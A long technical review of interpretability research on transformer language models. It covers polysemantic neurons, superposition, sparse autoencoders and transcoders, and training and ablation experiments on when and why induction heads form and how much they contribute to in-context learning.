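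Annotators also found concepts in random vectors, but about two-fifths as often as in the real values. The contrast is sharper for concepts based on meaning, which accounted for 24.9% of top tokens in GPT-2's real values and 4% in the random vectors. Whole layer outputs, which sum the values in a layer, were harder to read. Leaving out common words and punctuation, annotators could link only 19.7% of the outputs' top tokens to a concept for the Wikipedia model, and 11.8% for GPT-2.

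The veto idea was tested on the ten neurons with the largest contributions whenever a token rose to first place for good or the leading token fell. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons added an average of 1.3 to the logit of a rising token and 0.1 to that of a falling one, so leading tokens seem to fall mostly because others overtake them. The evidence is less clear in the Wikipedia model, where both averages were close to zero, although the largest single contribution was greater for rising tokens (1.2 against 0.5). In the last few layers of both models, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's logit.

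The researchers also changed GPT-2's output by choosing ten values whose top tokens were positive words, such as "safe" and "thank", and fixing their coefficients at 3. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so general prediction got somewhat worse. When they chose ten values with an automatic toxicity rating instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. The experiment shows that some values can be used to control word choice, but not that they normally keep GPT-2 from producing toxic text, because the researchers held the coefficients high regardless of the input.

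### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are known as polysemantic. The most influential explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in a small network that compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

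$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training makes the output $y$ as close as possible to the input $x$. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the directions must overlap once the network represents more than $m$ features.

Suppose three features are stored in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and $b = 0$. Each direction has an overlap of −0.5 with the other two. If only the first feature is active, multiplying by $W^\top$ gives $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and ReLU removes the negative numbers to recover $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly. If the first two are active, the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so both appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the output is zero. Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together. It also makes individual dimensions hard to interpret. For example, if the first feature points along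 the first dimension, that dimension responds to all three features.

One of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* developed both polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, and neurons with a single clear meaning in the same layer. Researchers see the same mix in real models. This fits the theory of superposition, but polysemantic neurons don't prove it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, and that even neurons in an untrained network may be polysemantic.

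### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need to find the directions and not just inspect neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do so. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, converts it into a longer list of feature activities $z$, and reconstructs the vector:

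$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser features but a worse reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature.

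An autoencoder trained on a feed-forward layer's output represents that output but doesn't show how the layer computed it. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as autoencoders.

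Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder features scored higher than autoencoder features on an automated test. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature. A scoring model then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones where the feature was active. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, the scoring model was right 74.6% of the time for autoencoder features and 85.4% for transcoder features. For Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 80.5% and 84.6%, although that transcoder had an additional linear path from input to output.

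### Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons?

Ye and colleagues compared autoencoders with ordinary feed-forward neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also tested transcoders for two of these models. They used the neurons' coefficients in place of feature activities, so the neurons required no additional training. In another version, they kept only the ten most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero.

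The table gives their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how much of the layer's output the method reproduces. Sparse probing is the test with simple classifiers described earlier. For the automatic score, a language model summarises when a feature is active and then predicts its activity on new text. For the human evaluation in the last column, one of the researchers looked at the top ten texts for each of 50 features per method.

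| Method | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Automatic score | Uninterpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.846 | 0.782 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 23 |
| All neurons | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.160 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 32 |
| Neurons, randomly initialised model | 1.000 | 0.798 | 0.679 | not tested |

Autoencoders scored slightly higher than neurons in sparse probing, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of about ±0.16 on each score. Their lead on the automatic score was larger, though most of it disappeared when only the ten most active neurons were included. Those ten neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so they are easier to describe partly because they leave out most of what the layer does.

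The human evaluation found 36 of 50 neurons uninterpretable, whereas the students in 2021 found patterns for every key. The studies used different models and different standards. In 2021, a pattern in three of 25 prefixes was enough, while Ye and colleagues asked whether a feature's ten texts showed a clear pattern as a whole. One person did their evaluation and was not supposed to know which method each feature came from, but correctly identified ordinary neurons 86% of the time. The transcoder did best in this evaluation, though 16 of its 27 interpretable features were superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

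Ye and colleagues also checked whether the two methods found the same things. For 66% of transcoder features, no neuron's value had a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more, and only 3.2% had a close match, with a similarity above 0.9. The comparison cannot show whether the transcoder separated mixed neurons into their parts, as its designers intend, or invented features that the layer does not use.

### Untrained models and random features

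Most of the trained neurons' score in sparse probing does not depend on what the model learned. The same is true of the autoencoder's score, which was only 0.048 higher than that of the untrained model's neurons. The untrained model probably does well because it still gives different words different activations, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to sentiment.

Heap and colleagues applied the same check to autoencoders by training them on Pythia models with randomised weights. In the larger models, automated explanations of the features scored about as well as those for the trained model. The standard score did not capture a difference in the features themselves. In randomised models they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

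Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They randomly set its feature directions or activation patterns, then either froze them or let the directions move only slightly during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 in a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

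Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

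The methods can also be compared by how many units a behaviour depends on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using incomplete sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They replaced all but the most important units with their average activity and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, about as few as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the layer's output instead of its neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Neurons did somewhat worse than autoencoder features under an older ranking method. Neurons can therefore be an efficient unit for one simple grammatical task, whether or not people can describe each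 of them.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Most descriptions of neurons, including those from 2021, are based on the texts that activate them most. For the Wikipedia model, the 25 prefixes that most activate a neuron are fewer than one in four million of the prefixes in the training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that such examples show only correlations and can suggest plausible but wrong explanations.

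Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. The test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If judges see only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "pet" and "animal" both fit perfectly. They need the other three to see that "animal" is too broad. A better score divides the number of pictures that fit both the neuron and the description by the number that fit either. This gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5.

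Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring neuron descriptions by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad. Only five reliably gave the altered descriptions lower scores, and judging only the strongest examples was one of the methods that failed. The 2021 results have the same weakness, because a key's top prefixes can end in "press" even if other sentences ending in "press" don't activate it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead asks human raters about inputs from the whole range of activations and measures how well their answers correlate with the neuron's activity.

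Paulo and colleagues sampled texts from ten levels of activity and found that explanations were less accurate at lower levels, with a steeper decline for autoencoders than for transcoders. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives each mixed neuron in Llama-3.1-8B several separate descriptions.

Different levels of activity in the same unit might also correspond to different concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with known topics and found that, in many units, each topic had its own roughly bell-shaped range. They then tried to make models fail on one topic without affecting the others. In GPT-2, setting half of the units to zero lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target news topic and by about 16 on the others. Setting them to zero only when their activity was in the target topic's range lowered accuracy by 85 and 6 points,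 respectively. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the narrower method still lowered accuracy on the other topics by 48 points, so the ranges overlapped considerably. The units in this study are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not feed-forward neurons, which may behave differently.

### Gated neurons at both ends of their range

Looking only at high activity is a particular problem for gated neurons, because they promote the tokens at the bottom of their vocabulary projection when their coefficient is strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B that predicts "when" if its coefficient is negative, which happens when the stream contains information about time but does not yet favour "when". If the stream neither contains information about time nor favours "when", the coefficient is positive and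 the neuron suppresses "when". Ye and colleagues used only texts with positive coefficients in their human evaluation, so they would have missed the neuron's role in predicting "when".

The study of gated neurons also compares what each neuron reads with what it writes, using only the weights of 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write in a direction similar or opposite to one they read (cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5), and the share reaches 50% in layers 7–11. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction already present in the stream, provided their gate vector also matches the stream. In all 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the directions they detect, while neurons in the last few layers tend to weaken them. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found the weakening neurons mostly in early layers, so descriptions of older models may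 not apply to newer ones.

Many gated neurons also appear to check for the same concept twice. Their gate and input vectors are almost perpendicular, but both overlap with the concept's direction. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of about 0.7 with $(1,1)$. A neuron with these two vectors has a large positive coefficient only when both numbers in the stream are positive, which is a more precise test than either vector alone. One OLMo neuron does this for "well". Its highest activity in a sample of 20 million tokens was on the "Oh" in "Oh, well". The researchers chose such examples from the last layers because they expected them to be easy to interpret, and they have not yet removed the neurons to see whether predictions change.

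## Training experiments: when and why induction heads form

Most evidence about feed-forward neurons comes from trained models. Researchers have studied induction heads during training as well, recording how they form and changing the model or its data to make them form earlier, later or hardly at all.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots from the training of 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, some with feed-forward layers and some without, and the larger ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference in token loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm) within a short period and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high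 at position 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads formed during what Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. The researchers place it at roughly 2.5–5 billion training tokens in general, which is 1–2% of a large model's training, and at about 1–3 billion in the small models. The loss also fell faster for a while in this period, producing a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had no bump.

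Changes in individual predictions also suggest induction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley". A general improvement in language ability would not explain why they became worse. This evidence comes from only one passage, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

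A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same phase change. The researchers found no scheduled change in the training settings to explain the timing. However, the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with their phase change. The researchers trained each model only once, and models with the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order.

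Olsson and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude that induction heads cause most in-context learning:

- They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each larger model, at intervals that doubled each time. Up to 810 million parameters, the snapshots closest to the phase change were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Two changes can easily seem simultaneous at that resolution.
- Both changes could have a common cause. For example, models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.
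- A constant token-loss difference does not imply a constant mechanism. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so maintaining the same gap becomes harder and may require something new.

The token-loss difference is also about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict tokens better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, so comparing the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't capture it.

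### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Each head received one additional trainable number $\alpha$, which mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts $\alpha$ into a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C D A, with $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.2$, the smeared key at B is 20% B's own key and 80% A's. The final A can therefore attend to B directly, without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

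If induction heads are responsible for the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction is one of several causes, only part of the improvement should shift to a different point in training. In the experiment, the one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

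The smeared-key experiment also weakens the common-cause objection, at least for the smallest models. A model with one attention layer cannot combine heads from different layers, so a general ability to combine them cannot explain its improvement. However, smeared keys allow more than induction, because a head can use them to search for any particular pair of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

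### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the sudden formation of induction heads in a small artificial task. Their two-layer attention-only model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and had to output the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them. It first learned to output one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and stayed at that level for a long time. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

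They suspected that several parts had to develop together, and illustrated this with a product of three quantities. In a simplified version with single numbers and a target of 1,

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

Each number's growth rate depends on the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 5 units of time to reach 0.2, while the product of all three rises only from 0.001 to 0.008. In the next 4.5 units they reach 0.9, and their product reaches 0.73. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops. With $b$ and $c$ held at 1, $a$ approaches its target smoothly from the start.

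Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to the transformer with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the activations of one part of the circuit with those of a perfect version and let the other parts learn. They kept only one head in the second layer to make the results easier to interpret.

| Part supplied in perfect form | What the model still had to learn | Loss during training |
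|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
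| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits have to form: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and often treated copying as easy. But when they increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn, which delayed the whole circuit, while matching was unaffected. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching but not copying.

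They also trained the model with each of its eight second-layer heads as the only active one. Every head learned the task alone, though later than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest induction head when all eight trained together. Models therefore form more induction heads than this task requires, and the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

### The order in which the parts form

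*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the process mathematically for a similar task, in which the input is $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items. The model has two attention layers with one head each. Unlike in a standard transformer, the heads have no value matrices, and each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, which keeps the output separate from what was already there.

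This model has $28D^2$ parameters, where $D$ is the dimension of each item (280,000 parameters for $D = 100$), but training stays within a 19-dimensional space. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred directions. Rotating all the item vectors together then leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient stays the same too. Multiples of the identity matrix are the only matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged. With similar arguments for the labels and positions, this reduces each block of weights to zero or to one or two adjustable numbers, 19 in total.

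In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each part of an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label with a matching record, and the third outputs that label. Training only these three numbers made the head form slightly earlier than before.

They then proved how long each part takes, under the further assumptions that only the three numbers can change, that all vectors are perpendicular, and that the question always concerns the last pair:

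$$T_{\text{output}} = \Theta(N), \qquad T_{\text{matching}} = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_{\text{previous token}} = \Theta(N^2)$$

$\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time grows in proportion to $N^2$ once $N$ is large, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The output forms first. An untrained head averages everything in the context, and this average contains a little of the correct label, in proportion to $1/N$. Matching forms next. It relies on the untrained first layer, which gives each label only a faint record of its item, so the gradient shrinks to about $1/N^2$. Once both are in place, the gradient on the previous-token head is strong, and that head forms quickly. The parts therefore form in the opposite order to their use in the finished circuit.

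In 2023, Reddy proposed a three-parameter model of an induction head by writing the attention scores directly as formulas. Those parameters correspond exactly to the three above. The newer result explains why gradient descent would find them in this simplified setting.

### Data that reward learning from context

A model can often solve a classification task either by using labelled examples in the prompt or by memorising the correct labels in its weights. Aoyama and colleagues summarise experiments from 2022 in which Chan and colleagues varied the training data for an image classification task. Models relied more on the prompt and less on memorised labels when the same classes appeared in clusters, when images within a class varied more, and when the labels of classes changed. Models became good at both only when some classes were much more common than others, following a skewed Zipfian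 distribution like that of word frequencies. Reddy later varied the amount of clustering continuously and also found that a skewed distribution matters.

Edelman and colleagues (2024) used Markov chains of order 1, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, with two to eight symbols and probabilities that kept changing. Training went through three stages. Suppose the sequence so far is A A B A B A B A:

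1. At first, the predictions were close to uniform, which here gives B a probability of 50%.
2. Next, they followed how often each symbol had occurred. B accounts for three of the eight symbols, or 37.5%.
3. Finally, they followed what had come after the current symbol. B came after A in three of four cases, or 75%.

The last stage requires an induction head, and Edelman and colleagues showed that it gives the best possible prediction for these chains.

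These synthetic tasks let researchers isolate a cause, but they favor learning induction much more strongly than ordinary text does. When labels or transition probabilities are random, a model has to use the context to succeed. In natural text, fixed statistics about words already predict a great deal, and Aoyama and colleagues point out that successive training batches are unlikely to have completely different distributions. The synthetic studies can therefore show how an induction head might form and what could delay it, but not why or when a language model forms one.

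An effect seen in a simplified task can run in the opposite direction in natural text. In the mathematical model above, more pairs in the context delay the induction head. In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues found a similar delay in an artificial recall task. But Aoyama and colleagues found that in models trained on web text, induction heads formed after fewer training updates when the context was longer. A longer context makes the right token harder to find in both kinds of task, but in natural text it also gives the model more predictions to learn from at each update and contains more repeated phrases.

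### Predicting the time of formation in natural text

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context length $C$. They defined the time of formation as the point where the highest prefix-matching score in the model begins its steep rise. After adding six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they fitted a formula to 35 models. It gives the number of training tokens before induction heads form:

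$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

For a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each,

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 16^{0.63} \times 1{,}024^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.7 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}$$

Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so this is about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many tokens. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%.

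Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. This is surprising because larger models learn many other things faster. The evidence covers models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but all six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This figure exaggerates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the number of tokens per update as a factor, and that number ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Predicting the number of updates is a harder test. When the researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

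The formula is also less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. They used about a million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens, so the formula predicts formation at roughly 370 million tokens, well before the observed 1–3 billion. Their contexts were four times longer than any in the fit, their data were different, and their learning rate rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have caused some of the delay. The exponents are probably more informative than the constant $T$ for models with other training settings.

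Forming induction heads earlier does not always produce a better model. With a context length of 1,024, larger batches made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss up to a batch size of 64. Beyond that, the final loss rose again.

### How much repetition is enough

Repetition in the training text is the obvious explanation for why language models learn induction. When contexts were 4, 8 or 16 tokens long, over 95% of the passages contained no repeated pair of tokens, and no induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues then separated two properties of repetition. Once a context has contained the pair A B, frequency is the share of tokens that repeat A, and reliability is how often B follows the repeated A.

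Researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text that imitated the word-pair statistics of web text, but they chose how often an earlier token recurred (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Induction heads seem to need reliable repeats, and a high frequency does not make up for low reliability.

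The boundary between success and failure was approximately

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

This requires a reliability of about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. The boundary comes from models with 64-token contexts, and the researchers imposed the repetition only on the second half of each sequence, so these numbers do not transfer directly to ordinary training data.

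In a further experiment with entirely artificial languages, no head reached a high prefix-matching score when each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats. This held even with frequency and reliability at 0.9, although some other measures showed partial induction behaviour. A skewed word distribution and word categories made a difference only near the boundary where induction heads begin to form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, for example, induction heads formed only in the language that had both of these properties and dependence between neighbouring words.

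### Training a model without the incentive to copy

If repetition drives the formation of induction heads, removing the training signal for predicting repeats should suppress them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a language model with 1 billion parameters. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the context, they kept the second token of the repeated pair in the input but left it out of the loss. They excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens this way.

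The experiment tested the model on 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, where it has to generate the answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one can appear among the examples by chance. A second version of the test removed examples that contained the correct answer.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Repeats left out of the loss |
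|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, repeated random sequences 93.5% of the time, so the smaller amount of training signal does not explain the loss of copying.

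The altered model had no phase change, but its few-shot accuracy on the second version of the test began to rise at about the same time as the ordinary model's. This kind of in-context learning therefore does not require strong induction heads to form abruptly. The 22.1% in the last row does not show that the altered model is better at these tasks, because the answer on this test is never a repeat, which favors a model that avoids repetition. The altered model's training rewarded it only for predicting tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, and six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the repeated token.

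The token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but became worse over training in the altered one. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared in the ordinary model too, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Most of the jump that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore probably an improvement in copying, so it is weak evidence about when models become able to learn a task from examples.

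The experiment weakened induction without eliminating it, because the altered model still had one strong prefix-matching head. Accuracy was also low on many tasks in both models. A stricter version, which left out near-repeats too, such as the same word with and without a leading space, did better than the ordinary model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with significant differences in the standard test. That version had lost over half its training signal, including some unrelated to copying. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave results similar to those of the main experiment.

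Prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model at its random initialization. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded were among the five strongest at the end of ordinary training. Random differences in the initial weights seem to influence which heads become induction heads.

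Wang and Murfet (2026) also controlled induction heads through the training data. They changed how much particular tokens counted in the loss, which made the heads form earlier, later or not at all in a 3-million-parameter language model. Few-shot tests could also separate copying from other abilities more directly. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts in which copying a similar example gives one answer and applying the mappings in the prompt gives another, and tracks which answer the model is more likely to give during training.

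### In-context learning that fades

In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can emerge and then fade if training continues for long enough, although the phase change suggests that it is permanent. They found this in settings where competing strategies can solve the task, such as using the labels in the prompt or memorising them. The 2024 clamping experiments cannot explain the fading, because their random labels leave the model nothing to memorise. Later work by Singh and colleagues, which Şahin and colleagues cite, found that competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads at different stages of training.

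Individual heads in language models change in a related way. In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, the prefix-matching scores of many heads rose high early in training and then fell, although the model remained good at repeating random sequences. A falling score in one head is therefore not evidence that the model is losing this ability. Copying may also keep developing after the usual measure has levelled off. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compares this to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

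Some of the declining heads may take on a different function. Yin and Steinhardt found that certain heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later became function vector heads. Induction could be a necessary first stage for function vector heads, but this evidence is correlational. In the altered model of Şahin and colleagues, function vector heads formed and contributed to few-shot accuracy even though strong induction heads were almost absent. A head may well change from one role to the other in ordinary training, but function vector heads do not seem to need a preceding burst of induction heads.

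## Ablation experiments: what induction heads contribute to in-context learning

Researchers have removed induction heads from trained models to find out how much the models rely on them, because training experiments show only when the heads form. Olsson and colleagues did this in 2022 to support the hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Later experiments on larger models seem to contradict one another, largely because researchers measured in-context learning differently and removed different heads.

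### The 2022 hypothesis

In its literal form, an induction head continues the sequence A B … A with B. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in larger models the same heads also follow a looser rule, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. This would let them do much more than repeat text. For example, when a French sentence follows its English original, a head could find the English word that matches the current French word, attend to the English word after it, and promote the French equivalent of that next word.

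Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence separately for the claims that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

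The causal grades rest mainly on ablations. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the token-loss difference, using snapshots from throughout the training of their small models. They kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they were in the normal run, so removing a previous-token head did not stop the induction heads from attending to the right place, as it would have if the patterns had been recomputed. The test therefore measures what a head contributes to the information passing through the model, but not its effect on where later heads attend.

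From the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. Removing most other heads increased the difference. This is a side effect of the measure, which grows when early predictions worsen more than later ones. For example, if removing a head raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.3 at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.7 at the 500th, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the context makes up for part of the damage, because some tokens can be predicted either from context or from general knowledge of language.

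In models with feed-forward layers, Olsson et al. considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because it could also come from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers. They ran no ablations on their large models. The computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model, and they estimated that a model 1,000 times as large would take about 10,000 times as much. For large models, they extrapolated the claim from small ones.

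### Induction heads that translate and match patterns

The mechanistic part of the evidence for large models consists of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that passed the usual test on repeated random tokens and also did something more abstract. They present three:

- One head repeats names, phrases and whole sentences from earlier in a text. It has a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89.
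- Another works on sentences in English, French and German, and attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. It does not always raise the logit of the right word directly, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further.
- A third handles lines made of two words and a number, where the number depends on the categories of the words. At "January bird", it attends mainly to the label of "April fish", which also consists of a month and an animal, and not to that of "grey bird". On similar problems it gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions.

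These examples show that the same head can do both literal and looser matching. However, the researchers chose the heads as illustrations and did not remove them to see whether translation or classification got worse. The examples make it plausible that induction heads support abstract tasks in large models, but do not show how much the heads contribute.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

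In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated heads in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama, 1% is about ten of 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

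Some of their tasks use artificial patterns with meaningless labels. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random letters have "Bar". In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table shows per cent accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and task | Full model | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
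|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
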